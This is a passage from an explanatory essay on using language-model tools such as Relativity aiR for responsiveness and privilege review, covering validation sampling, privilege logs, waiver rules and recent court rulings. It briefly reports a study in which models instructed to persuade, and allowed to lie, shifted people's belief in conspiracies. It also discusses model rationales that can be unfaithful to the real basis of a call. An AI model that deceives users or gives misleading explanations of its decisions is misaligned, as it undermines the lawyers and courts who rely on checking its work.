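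A fairer procedure treats agreements and disagreements alike. Two lawyers code the whole sample separately, on a screen that hides the tool's call, score, rationale and citations. A senior lawyer then settles any differences in their coding, also without seeing the tool's output. The team compares the result with the tool's calls only after that. This means reading 1,000 documents a second time.

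If that costs too much, the senior lawyer can reread all 50 disagreements and a random selection of the agreements. Someone else should first mix the documents together and remove any sign of who made which call. In the example, rereading a quarter of the 880 documents that both sides called not responsive would turn up about 3 of the 12 shared misses. Multiplying by four gives the correct total here, but an estimate based on 3 documents is very rough. Whichever method it uses, the team should report recall before and after the changes, and the number of codes changed in each direction.

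### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

These precautions matter more because people often can't spot a bad explanation, as an early experiment suggests. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The crowdworkers relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that the explanations may not reliably replace reading the source passages, especially when the stakes are high.

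Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested newer models on 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models raised and lowered belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that debunked them.

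This is only indirect evidence about document review. The researchers told the models to persuade and allowed them to lie, whereas a review tool only has to explain its decision. A lawyer also has the document and can check the explanation against it. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent argument can seem informative to a reader and be wrong. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, so a lawyer misled by a rationale may well recover after reading the document carefully, if they have a reason to look again.

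Johnson has seen something similar among his company's clients and partners. He writes that they are more inclined to assume the output is correct than they were with earlier TAR tools, and suggests that readable rationales may explain this "unearned confidence". This is only his impression, but it goes against his commercial interest, since his company sells reviews that use these tools. He proposes training as the solution, but hiding the rationales while lawyers code the sample is probably more dependable, because the lawyers then don't have to resist a good argument.

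Johnson's own performance figures need the same scrutiny. He reports 98% recall and 70% precision in a review of 51,000 documents that used aiR for Review, and recall averaging above 90% across the company's matters. He describes the results as validated but doesn't give margins of error or the number of responsive documents in the samples, or say whether the lawyers coded blind. If a sample contained 50 responsive documents, 98% recall would mean the tool missed one, and the true recall could be below 90% even if the lawyers coded every sampled document correctly.

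### Human reviewers disagree too

A defender of the tool could object that lawyers' codes are too inconsistent to serve as the standard, and there is plenty of evidence of inconsistency. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) reprints a comparison of seven reviews of the same documents, in which any two reviews agreed on 66% to 85% of the documents. Some commentators have concluded from such results that responsiveness is a matter of opinion, which would make it impossible to measure anyone's accuracy.

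Grossman and Cormack used a game to show that reviewers can agree and still be wrong. They asked eleven well-known people in e-discovery, mostly lawyers and judges, to look at 25 letter T's and pick out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. The players gave nine different sets of answers and scored from 48% to 96%, even though a ruler would have settled every case. Two players decided that none of the T's were taller, so they agreed completely, but each was right about only 64% of the letters. A lawyer and a review tool can likewise agree because they both miss the same documents.

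The main part of the study uses documents from a 2009 evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Law students and contract attorneys coded 49,285 documents. The teams whose search methods were being tested could appeal any code they disagreed with, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. The teams appealed 2,976 codes and won 2,652 of the appeals. Scores based on the original codes differed dramatically from the final ones, so a search method's score can depend heavily on who settles disagreements and which ones they settle. The process has the same weakness as rechecking only the disagreements, because the senior lawyer never saw the codes that nobody appealed.

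Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of documents whose codes had been overturned. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, with only about 5% open to argument, though they had expected mostly borderline documents. In one case, the request was about destroying documents, and a first reviewer had marked an email responsive because it contained "rip it to shreds", a figure of speech. Both researchers acknowledge that they had taken part in the evaluation, so they were not independent judges. They also looked only at overturned codes, so these percentages are not error rates for a whole review. But the study is good evidence that careful reading can settle most disagreements about responsiveness.

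It also shows that even an expert may decide differently when she rereads a document. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests. Cormack disagreed with her decision on one document and found nine others arguable, so she reread all ten in random order without seeing the earlier codes. She repeated her original decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These documents were unusually difficult, and she was presumably more consistent on the rest. Still, this is a good reason to have two people code a validation sample.

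Before she reread the documents, Grossman could probably have given a sensible reason for each of her original decisions, including the three she later reversed. Human reviewers typically record a code and no reason, so a reviewer who has to justify a call months later must reread the document and work out why the call might be right. A model's rationale at least dates from the same run as its call, but a person may remember what a supervisor said about difficult documents and can answer questions about it. For both, the way to test the call is to have someone else read the document without seeing the explanation.

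Ahmadia and colleagues also warn against treating human review as a gold standard. They cite Omrani and colleagues' study of the GPT-4 prototype, in which human reviewers had recall of about 55% and the model had 96%. Relativity published that study, so its figures are also a vendor's claim. The size of the gap depends on who decided which documents were actually responsive, and whether they had seen the model's reasons first.

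## Reasons for privilege calls and the privilege log

Reviewers can settle most disagreements about responsiveness by reading the document carefully, because the answer is usually in it, but privilege is harder to settle that way. In an invented example, Dana Ruiz emailed Helen Marsh in April 2024, "Seal 14 leaked again. Can we keep shipping while we retest, or does that cause us a problem? Please don't forward this." The company directory lists Marsh as Vice President, Product Risk. The email is plainly responsive to a request for documents about seal failures, but nobody can tell from the text whether it is privileged.

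### Facts outside the document

Attorney-client privilege depends on a lawyer's involvement, confidentiality and a legal purpose, and each of these raises a question about Ruiz's email:

- Was Marsh acting as a lawyer? Her title doesn't suggest it, but some lawyers hold business jobs, and some do legal and business work for the same company.
- Did the email stay confidential? Ruiz asked Marsh not to forward it, which doesn't show that Marsh complied.
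- Did Ruiz want legal advice or business advice? The "problem" could be a lawsuit or an angry customer.

Work product protection similarly depends on why someone prepared the material. A test report can look the same whether an engineer wrote it for the design team or for a lawyer preparing for trial.

The applicable law also varies. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article V. Privileges* (2023), state law governs privilege in a civil case when state law governs the claim or defense. Relativity's overview page *aiR for Privilege* describes a tool that looks for privileged documents under US standards generally, and leaves users to decide whether those criteria meet the requirements that apply to them.

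### What the other side is entitled to know

Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that withholds a document as privileged to claim the privilege expressly and describe what it is withholding. The description must allow the other side to assess the claim, but "without revealing information itself privileged or protected".

Most parties do this with a privilege log, which traditionally has an entry for each withheld document. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the rules do not mandate a log, and the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Privilege Logs* notes that the rule doesn't specify how a party must meet its obligation. Since December 2025, amendments adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) have required the parties' discovery plan to state their views on when and how they will comply. They could use the plan to agree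 on whether software may draft the entries, though the amendments don't mention AI.

Courts want facts in privilege log entries. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana asks whether each entry gives facts that would establish every element of the privilege. It focuses on the description and gives little weight to conclusory claims. By that standard, an entry that reads only "confidential email, attorney-client privilege" would fail. *Johnson v. Ford Motor Company* (2015), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, records a ruling that Ford's supplemental log was insufficient under Rule 26(b)(5)(A) in a dispute over 132 documents.

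A party with a poor log does not always lose its privilege, because a judge can read the documents privately (in camera). In *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (2015), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, a state agency submitted the documents behind 40 challenged entries. The court said this allowed it to decide whether the agency had properly claimed the privilege, regardless of any defects in the log.

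### What the tool is told, and what it returns

aiR for Privilege gets some of the missing facts from people before it makes its calls. The software first sorts email domains into law firms and third parties. It then works out which addresses belong to the same person and, according to Relativity's *Validate Entities*, predicts from signatures and the language of documents who has a legal role. The review team confirms or corrects these predictions. In a further step, it can give each person or domain one of three labels:

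- Privilege conferring, for someone whose involvement can make a communication privileged, such as the company's outside lawyer.
- Privilege neutral, for someone whose involvement makes no difference, such as a lawyer in a business role.
- Privilege breaking, for someone whose involvement defeats the privilege, such as opposing counsel.

Relativity's *Confirm Privilege Status* recommends doing this last step with the client, who may know things that the documents don't show. Arnold & Porter report that one of their attorneys spent nearly two weeks researching and labeling people and firms for about 500,000 documents.

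The labels are still crude. Marsh gets a single label for the whole matter, though she might give legal advice on Monday and approve a shipping schedule on Tuesday. Relativity's suggested workflow gives "Head of Compliance" and "Regulatory Affairs" as examples of email signatures that indicate a legal role, but people with those titles are not always lawyers. The software can also reuse decisions about people in later matters for the same client, which makes the calls more consistent but can carry a mistake about Marsh from one lawsuit into the next.

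The results screen in Relativity's *aiR for Privilege Analysis* shows a prediction, a category, a rationale with considerations, a draft log description and citations. When the tool predicts that an email is privileged, the category shows whether all of the message seems privileged, only part of it does, the answer is unclear, or a lawyer is present but nobody seeks or gives legal advice. Emails in the last category are mostly false alarms, which Relativity accepts because it designed the tool to miss as little privileged material as possible. Arnold & Porter found the categories very useful for deciding what people should check, but relied little on the rationales and considerations.

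According to Relativity's *Privilege results fields*, aiR for Privilege keeps its call if at least one citation is valid, but adds a warning to the rationale if others fail the check. It returns no result only when every citation fails. aiR for Review, by contrast, withdraws the score when it detects an ungrounded citation.

Another vendor, Everlaw, makes a bolder claim for its citations in *Generative AI's Impact on Ediscovery*, which says that one click shows "exactly which passage led the AI" to mark a document as privileged. A citation doesn't establish that for any kind of call. With privilege, the decisive fact may also be missing from the document, such as the fact that Marsh is a lawyer, which Ruiz's email doesn't mention.

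### One email, three texts

The team learns that Marsh is the company's associate general counsel as well as a vice president, so it labels her privilege conferring. The model classifies Ruiz's email as privileged, the company withholds it, and the other side challenges the claim. By then, three texts might describe the email in similar words.

| Text | Invented wording | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
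| Rationale, which the model writes for the review team | Ruiz asks Helen Marsh, an attorney, for confidential legal advice on whether continued shipments create liability. | A lawyer should check this email for privilege. |
| Log entry, which the company serves on the other side | April 3, 2024. Email from D. Ruiz (engineer) to H. Marsh (associate general counsel) requesting legal advice regarding product shipments. Attorney-client privilege. | The company has claimed the privilege and described the email so that the other side can assess the claim. |
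| Declaration, which Marsh signs under penalty of perjury for the court | I am a licensed attorney. I understood Ruiz to be asking about the company's legal exposure, and I answered that question. Another manager decided what to ship. I did not share the email. | Marsh acted as a lawyer, treated the question as a legal one and kept the email confidential. |

All three texts describe the email as a request for legal advice, but on different grounds. The model inferred this from Marsh's label and Ruiz's wording. In the log, the company asserts it, and the company's lawyers are responsible for that assertion. Marsh reports what she did and understood at the time, and the other side may be able to question her about it. She can't be certain what Ruiz had in mind, so the company might need a declaration from Ruiz too.

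Copying the model's words into another document adds no evidence. If a lawyer drafts Marsh's declaration from the rationale and she signs it without remembering the email, the declaration only repeats the model's inference.

Now suppose the model relied only on the label and would have marked anything Ruiz sent to Marsh as privileged, including a lunch invitation. The rationale is then unfaithful, because it attributes the call to a request for legal advice. The log entry can still be adequate, because Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires a description of the document, not an account of how the company identified it. If the description is accurate and Marsh can prove the facts, the company can properly withhold this email despite the model's bad reason.

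The bad reason leads to mistakes on other documents. For example, the company might now withhold the lunch invitation too. Adding a lawyer to ordinary emails, as in the earlier test, could reveal the problem. People make the same mistake. HaystackID's *Defensible by Design* (2026) reports on a conference panel that the e-discovery company sponsored. In it, Home Depot's corporate counsel Nirav Shah describes rushed attorneys who withhold meeting invitations because they think any email with a lawyer's name is privileged.

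Conversely, a rationale can be faithful even though the call it explains rests on a false premise. Suppose the model relied on Marsh's label and Ruiz's question, and its rationale accurately reports both. But Marsh had moved out of the legal department in 2022, and by April 2024 she only managed product risk, so the email is probably not privileged. Testing the model would not reveal the mistake, because finding it requires knowing what Marsh's job was that April.

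### Log entries drafted by software

The same tool drafts a log description for every document it predicts is privileged. Relativity's *Use Draft Log Descriptions* gives the usual formula as the type of document, the legal action and the subject, for example "Email providing legal advice of counsel regarding financial planning."

That sentence might be enough in a log that also gives the date and the names and roles of everyone on the email. On its own, it would probably fail the Louisiana test, because it doesn't identify the lawyer and because "providing legal advice" is the conclusion the other side wants to check.

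The formula is a poor fit for emails in which a lawyer is present but nobody seeks or gives advice. The tool predicts that these emails are privileged, so it drafts descriptions for them too. The formula calls for a legal action, but emails in this category have none by definition. A lawyer who reads only the draft could miss the contradiction.

Attachments are another weak point. When an attachment is privileged because of the email it came with, Relativity suggests adapting the email's description, for example to "Excel file attached to email providing legal advice". But an ordinary business record does not generally become privileged just because someone sends it to a lawyer. If Ruiz had attached her test figures, the other side would learn about the email from the adapted description but almost nothing about the spreadsheet, and the team would need a separate reason to withhold the spreadsheet.

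The HaystackID panel called AI-drafted log descriptions a "safe, low-risk winner" and treated AI privilege calls as high-risk. The article's publisher used AI to help write it. Shah's reason is that attorneys work faster when they check and adjust a draft against the document than when they write from scratch. This makes sense if they open the document and have already decided, on other grounds, to withhold it. It is less reassuring when the work is done very quickly. The panel's moderator, a HaystackID executive, said her organization had handled nearly 300,000 documents for a privilege log in just over a business week. At one minute each, checking that many entries would take about 5,000 hours, or 100 people working 50 hours each. The article doesn't say how many people checked them.

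No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an AI-drafted log entry satisfies Rule 26(b)(5)(A), or whether AI screening is a reasonable precaution against disclosing privileged documents. The 2026 rulings that lawyers discuss in connection with AI and privilege concern litigants who used chatbots to prepare their own cases. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) summarizes one in which the court declined to require a privilege log specific to AI material. That ruling did not address whether software could write a log.

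### When a privileged email goes out by mistake

A wrong call can also send a privileged document to the other side. Suppose Marsh was acting as a lawyer after all, but the team had labeled her privilege neutral. The tool would then mark Ruiz's email not privileged, and the company would produce it. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* lists a wrong label and a failure to connect all of a person's addresses among the possible causes of missed documents.

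Producing a privileged document can waive the privilege, which means the company loses the right to keep it confidential. Courts used to disagree about accidents. According to the explanatory note to Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a few courts held that only an intentional disclosure was a waiver, and a few held that any disclosure was. Most asked whether the party had been careless and slow to ask for the document back. Rule 502(b) adopts the majority approach for disclosures in federal proceedings. The company keeps its privilege if it meets three conditions:

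- the disclosure was inadvertent;
- the company took reasonable steps to prevent it;
- the company promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error.

The note also says that an inadvertent disclosure can never waive privilege over other communications on the same subject. The company might lose the privilege for Ruiz's email, but it would not have to hand over the rest of Marsh's advice about the seals.

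Reasonable steps don't have to include reading every page. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing the Costs of Privilege Reviews and Logs* cites a court's concern that record-by-record review of millions of documents could cost far more than the case justifies, and suggests that parties could use electronic search tools instead. The argument probably extends to a language model, but a court would still look at how carefully the team used it.

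Relativity estimates the tool's recall for privileged documents at more than 99%, without explaining how it measured this. Even at 99% recall, a company may still need Rule 502's protection. Suppose it runs the tool on 400,000 documents it would otherwise produce. The tool marks 60,000 as privileged, of which 19,800 really are, and misses another 200. Recall is 99%, and 200 privileged documents are about to go to the other side. A random sample of 1,500 from the 340,000 marked not privileged would have about a 40% chance of containing none of the 200. By the rule of three, such a sample would be consistent with as many as 680 missed documents, or recall of about 97%.

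Relativity recommends reading a sample of the documents marked not privileged to confirm that the rationales and considerations are correct. If the rationale for Ruiz's email is that no attorney took part, a reviewer who doesn't know that Marsh is a lawyer will probably agree. The company also suggests searching for words such as "counsel" and "attorney" in documents where the team has not identified a lawyer. This is a sensible way to find lawyers the team has overlooked, but Ruiz's email contains none of the suggested words. Checking the labels against the client's list of its lawyers would be more likely to catch the mistake.

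### Whether stored rationales help

*Recognized for excellence using Relativity aiR for Privilege*, a marketing piece by the consulting firm Control Risks, presents the tool's rationales and other outputs as a way to explain privilege decisions to courts and regulators. After an accidental disclosure, rationales could also help the company meet the third condition. If the rationale is that no attorney took part, the company can trace the error to Marsh's label, find her other emails and ask for all of them back within a day or two. The note lists the time taken to correct the error among the factors courts have considered, though no single factor decides the question.

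The rationales are less useful for showing that the company took reasonable steps beforehand, because they don't record what people did. A judge would want to know who labeled the people, whether the client checked the labels, how many documents lawyers sampled and what they did about the errors they found.

The considerations could even hurt the company if the other side obtained them. The one for Ruiz's email might read, "If Marsh was acting as counsel, this email may be privileged." The other side could argue that the company produced the email despite a written warning. The company could answer that the tool routinely writes such counterarguments and that nobody can follow up on 340,000 of them. A judge might well accept this, but less readily if a simple search for "acting as counsel" would have found the warning. The company's answer would be weaker still if the tool had put the email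 in its borderline category and nobody had read it.

A party can avoid most of this argument by getting a court order under Rule 502(d) before it produces anything. The order can provide that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege there or in any other federal or state proceeding. A private agreement binds only the parties who made it, unless a court includes it in an order. Crowell & Moring says that parties with a 502(d) order can produce documents with little or no privilege review, as long as they comply with its terms. Liz Gary of Morgan Lewis told the HaystackID panel that she might not use an AI tool without one.

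With a suitable order, the company no longer has to prove that its screening was reasonable, so the quality of the model's reasons hardly matters to waiver. The wording is important because an order that protects only careful disclosures would bring back the dispute about reasonable steps. No order can make the other side forget what it has read. Rule 502 also doesn't change the law on whether a communication was privileged, so if the other side disputes privilege when the company asks for Ruiz's email back, the company will still need Marsh's declaration.

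## What litigators have claimed and what courts have examined

A Rule 502(d) order can settle waiver disputes in advance, but it doesn't help a company whose opponent thinks it missed responsive documents. Some lawyers and vendors say the model's rationales help answer that complaint, but in the best-known disputes, judges have looked at other evidence.

### What practitioners claim for the rationales

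Underwood, an e-discovery lawyer at Kilpatrick Townsend, wrote *Secret Weapons of AI-Assisted Legal Review* as a guest post for Relativity's blog. Underwood claims that aiR's rationales, considerations, citations and scores turn a "black box" into an "auditable partner". Kilpatrick Townsend published a short notice of the post under the same title, which adds that these fields help legal teams "understand and trust the tool's decisions". Underwood wrote both, so they are one lawyer's opinion, not separate endorsements from a vendor and a law firm.

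At different points, the post makes all four claims that a rationale might support. The safest is that a citation lets an attorney verify that a decision rests on the document's text. That helps show that a single decision is correct, at least for documents marked responsive.

Underwood goes further, saying that rationales and citations reveal "exactly why aiR coded a document a certain way", which is a claim about what caused the model's decision. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, makes the same kind of claim, saying a reviewer can use the narrative reasoning to "identify precisely why the software miscoded the document". Both want to help lawyers fix faulty instructions, but the experiments on model explanations don't justify "exactly" or "precisely", and Underwood doesn't describe a test that would.

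The post also suggests that when rationales and citations are clear and consistently match the project's criteria, a team can confidently code large groups of documents at once. This is a claim about the whole review. Underwood proposes that quality-control staff look at borderline scores and flagged considerations instead of doing "targeted random sampling". That check would miss a responsive document with a score of 1 and a confident rationale. The post later mentions random samples and elusion tests, but only as one option, when they should be a condition of bulk coding.

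Finally, Underwood calls the fields "an audit trail of sorts", which comes closest to the claim that people supervised the process. In accounting, an audit trail lets a checker trace a figure back to the transaction behind it. A rationale and its citation let a checker trace a decision back to a passage, but not to the lawyer who wrote the instructions or to anyone who checked the result.

CDS, an e-discovery company, says that aiR is "built to show its work". However, a lawyer can't assume that a rationale helped produce the model's decision, because the model may have written it after deciding.

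### Practitioners who rely on validation

In describing its webinar *Built-In Validation, Built-In Confidence*, Relativity directly addresses how a legal team can prove that the AI is getting decisions right, and its answer is "Validation." Elsewhere, it calls precision and recall "the right thing to measure" in document review. Traylor credits these metrics with much of the courts' acceptance of TAR. She also says that rationales help to minimize the "black box" perception of AI. This claim is modest because a convincing but unfaithful rationale would improve the perception just as well.

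Sexton, in *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review*, describes a contract lawsuit in which his company, JND eDiscovery, ran the review with aiR. He changed some facts to protect confidentiality. Searches and other restrictions reduced the collection from 821,523 documents to 197,010 for aiR. The team sorted 46 production requests into 10 topics, wrote a prompt for each topic, and revised the prompts over 13 rounds using 206 documents.

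Sexton says this stage builds "gut-level confidence", while validation measures how well the prompts work. For validation, two attorneys coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and the tool reviewed the same sample. The team then calculated confidence intervals for recall and precision. The client gave the other side those intervals and a description of the process before running the tool on the full set. The other side responded well, and the tool then marked 32,172 documents responsive.

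The attorneys spent 14 of their 19.5 hours on validation. Sexton mentions rationales only in passing, as something the technology can provide, and does not include them in his account of what the client disclosed.

His sample has limits too. About 14% of the documents were responsive, so the sample of 1,000 would have included about 140 responsive ones. If the tool had found 90% of those, the margin of error for recall would be about 5 percentage points either way. Sexton also doesn't say whether the attorneys coded without seeing the tool's answers. Still, the other side received figures relevant to how much the review would find. Because the parties agreed, no judge had to decide whether the figures were good enough.

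### What judges asked for before language models

In Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe (2008), a federal case in Maryland, the defendants used about 70 keywords to screen their files for privileged documents, but still handed over 165 documents that they later said were privileged. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm held that they had waived the privilege because they had not shown that the search was reasonable. They had not told him what the keywords were, why they chose them, what qualifications the people who selected them had, or whether anyone had tested the search by sampling.

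Grimm wanted people to explain their method, and a model's rationales would leave most of his questions unanswered. They might repeat the lawyers' criteria, but they would not show who wrote them, what that person knew about the case, or whether anyone checked the documents the search did not retrieve.

Judge Andrew Peck considered predictive coding, an early form of TAR, in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012). He approved TAR for appropriate cases with many documents, provided that counsel used a reasonable process with quality control and kept the effort proportionate. Peck, now retired from the bench, summarizes the ruling in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), an alert for the law firm DLA Piper.

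Peck wrote in a 2011 magazine article, "Search, Forward", which he quoted in the opinion, that if someone challenged predictive coding in his court, he would want to know what the party had done and why it produced defensible results. He might be less interested in the science inside the software's black box than in whether it found responsive documents with reasonably high recall and precision. He added that the other side might get to see the training documents and how counsel had coded them, but that counsel would not have to explain those coding decisions.

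Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, note that courts have pointed to "transparency" as an answer to the black-box problem, and they cite Da Silva Moore. In that case, the defendant had agreed to show the plaintiffs its non-privileged training documents, including those it had coded as not responsive, so the plaintiffs could read them and disagree with the coding. A vendor could argue that written rationales supply the same transparency, but an explanation from the software would not have given the plaintiffs that chance.

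In 2015, Peck wrote in Rio Tinto v. Vale that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to. He also wrote that courts were split on how much a party had to disclose when it had not agreed to be open. He suggested other ways to check the work, such as estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production, and sampling the documents marked not responsive, none of which requires a reason for any individual decision.

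### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Winston & Strawn's article *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) reported that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI for responsiveness calls. It predicted that human judgment would remain central to those calls in 2026 and listed questions courts had not answered, including how to measure error rates and how much validation is enough.

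About six months later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California ruled on a dispute over aiR in Schulte v. LinkedIn. She signed the 12-page order on June 30, 2026, and the court entered it the next day. The plaintiffs are LinkedIn Premium subscribers who say LinkedIn monopolized the market for professional social networking and overcharged them. The fullest account of the ruling is ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, which its publisher prepared with help from AI tools.

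On May 15, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings for narrowing its files and said aiR would then filter out non-responsive documents. The plaintiffs asked for more detail on May 23. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final responsiveness decisions, and that people were checking samples "taken from each responsiveness type". The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

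The plaintiffs made three requests about this process, and Beeler denied them all.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Why Beeler refused |
|---|---|
| Stop LinkedIn from using search strings before aiR | They had not shown that any of the 25 strings was deficient, and earlier TAR cases had allowed the same sequence |
| Make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of all 19 custodians | The files of two custodians alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so the cost would be out of proportion |
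| Make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool | LinkedIn had already disclosed what the ESI order required, and the plaintiffs had identified no specific deficiency in its production |

She did order the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days, and the plaintiffs could return to court if the parties could not agree on changes.

### Discovery on discovery

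The request for metrics failed partly because courts dislike "discovery on discovery", or requests for information about how the other side searched and reviewed documents. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* quotes the test, which Beeler took from Taylor v. Google (2024). Under that test, such information is typically irrelevant to the merits of the case and rarely worth the cost. A party can get it by showing a "specific deficiency" in the production, but not by "mere speculation".

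The only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was that aiR's target population was 204,444 documents. Beeler held that the number alone did not justify their request. It counts the documents aiR reviewed and doesn't show how many responsive documents the tool or the search strings missed.

The parties' ESI order weakened the plaintiffs' position. It required a party to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, and Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the parties negotiated the order in 2023 without provisions for AI review and never tried to amend it. The plaintiffs asked a judge for nearly the same figures that the parties in James v. Cerebras had agreed to exchange.

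As ComplexDiscovery notes, this leaves the two sides in unequal positions. Only the producing party has the documents needed to measure elusion, so the other side has to find a gap in the production before it can learn how large it might be. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and looking for missing custodians or email threads.

In the pump case, a customer might have kept its own copy of an email in which Dana Ruiz reported a leak. If the company never produced that email, the other side would have a specific document to show the judge. The judge might then want to know how many similar emails the company missed.

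Lawyers who have recall figures can use them to challenge a production. An April 2025 filing in the Delaware Court of Chancery (hosted by Counsel Stack, 2025) criticizes one party, LiquiFi, for producing less than 4% of the responsive documents in its data. The court had already appointed a special discovery magistrate and said that the defendants did not appear to have made a reasonable effort to find responsive documents.

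Search strings could also cause LinkedIn to miss responsive documents without knowing it. ACEDS explains that when a party uses two filters in a row, a document must get through both, and each can miss responsive material. Suppose LinkedIn's strings caught 80% of the responsive documents and aiR found 90% of those. Together they would find 72% (0.8 × 0.9). A random sample of the 204,444 documents would show recall of about 90%, because it would contain none of the documents that the strings removed.

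### What nobody asked Beeler to decide

The plaintiffs never objected to aiR making the final decisions. Berman and colleagues say this issue "was not the subject of a ruling", though they take the lack of dispute as a sign of growing acceptance. No one presented evidence of errors in those decisions, and LinkedIn did not have to prove they were correct.

Lawyers have described the ruling in different ways. Baker McKenzie's *Early court approval for AI document review* (2026) says the court found LinkedIn's AI-assisted responsiveness review reasonable and proportional. In the DLA Piper alert, Peck and his co-author Reema Holz say that no federal court before Schulte had let generative AI make the final responsiveness calls. In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), Toal, Chepiga and Gotler write that Beeler did not declare that she was approving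 the use of AI.

The last reading fits the quoted parts of the order best. The passage about meeting the "reasonableness and proportionality standards" concerns the search terms used before technology-assisted review, not the accuracy of aiR's calls. Peck and Holz are right that Beeler let the workflow stand, but no objection to the calls was before her.

Toal and colleagues also write that LinkedIn's use of aiR was defensible because of the process around it, including sampling and validation. LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs that people were checking samples, but Beeler refused to make the company disclose the resulting error rates. Her ruling therefore depended on a description of the check, not its results. That would not satisfy an auditor, but Beeler only had to decide whether the plaintiffs were entitled to more information.

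The rationales seem to have played no part. The plaintiffs did not ask LinkedIn to disclose them, and none of the detailed accounts of the order reports that LinkedIn offered them as proof or that Beeler relied on them. ACEDS and ComplexDiscovery mention that aiR writes a rationale for each decision, but only when describing the product. Commentators can leave things out, so this is not conclusive.

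Traylor does not mention model-written rationales in *When the Court Doesn't Blink*, her post about the ruling for Relativity's blog. She credits LinkedIn's disclosures and its human sampling, and calls elusion and error rates "very relevant" to defending a review. She works for Relativity, which advertises the rationales, so she would presumably have said so if Beeler had praised them.

### A sample of 300 documents in FTC v. Uber

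On July 2, 2026, the day after the court entered the order in Schulte, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examine Uber's document review more closely. He sits in the same district as Beeler. Uber was using conventional TAR, not a language model.

eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes the order at length. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% done, so the FTC expected about 72,000 in total and called the number shockingly low. Uber replied that the 25% estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would probably be around 156,000. Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents responsive. Uber thought this was because the search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

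The FTC asked Hixson to raise the recall target for the review from 75% to 85%. He refused because Uber's production deadline was 11 days away. But to check whether Uber was training the software badly, he ordered it to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive in the first training set. He wrote, "There is no real way to answer that question without data." If the sample showed bad training, he could order Uber to retrain the model.

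Uber objected that the training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that documents marked responsive would then be work product too, so no review would ever lead to a production. He also pointed out that in Winfield v. City of New York (2017), which both sides had cited, the court had ordered a sample of 300 documents.

Suppose 15 of the 300 sampled documents, or 5%, turn out to be responsive. For every 1,000 training documents, Uber's reviewers had marked about 100 responsive and 900 not responsive, so they would have missed about 45 responsive documents (5% of 900). If all 100 were correct, the reviewers would have recognized 100 of 145 responsive documents, or 69%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 58% to 79%, because the sample is small. The FTC still would not know the recall of the final production, since the software could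 add errors.

Uber wanted the sample to come from the software's output, but the FTC preferred the first training set because it wanted to see whether the coding had gone wrong from the start. Hixson agreed with the FTC, partly because Uber could deliver that sample by July 10, before production was complete.

LinkedIn had no training set, so Beeler could not have ordered the same sample. The closest equivalent would be a random sample of documents that aiR had marked not responsive. It would test the lawyers' instructions and how the model applied them together. If the other side disputed a document, a rationale might help the parties find the sentence in the instructions that caused the disagreement.

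It isn't clear why the FTC got its sample when the LinkedIn plaintiffs got nothing, since both started from a number they found suspicious. Berman and colleagues emphasize that in Schulte the court held the parties to the disclosures in their ESI order, and they expect courts to reach different conclusions where no such order exists. The requests also differed. The FTC had a specific theory about the coding that could be tested on only 300 documents, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted the results of LinkedIn's own quality control. Even so, the two judges may simply have disagreed about how much weight to give a suspicious number.

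### A more cautious tribunal in the UK

In December 2025, the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal considered AI-assisted review in Gormsen v. Meta Platforms. ComplexDiscovery, relying on the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal declined to require or forbid the technology. The tribunal regarded AI as neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when used to assist human reviewers under rigorous checks, but it questioned whether tools built on language models could handle a case of that size and complexity.

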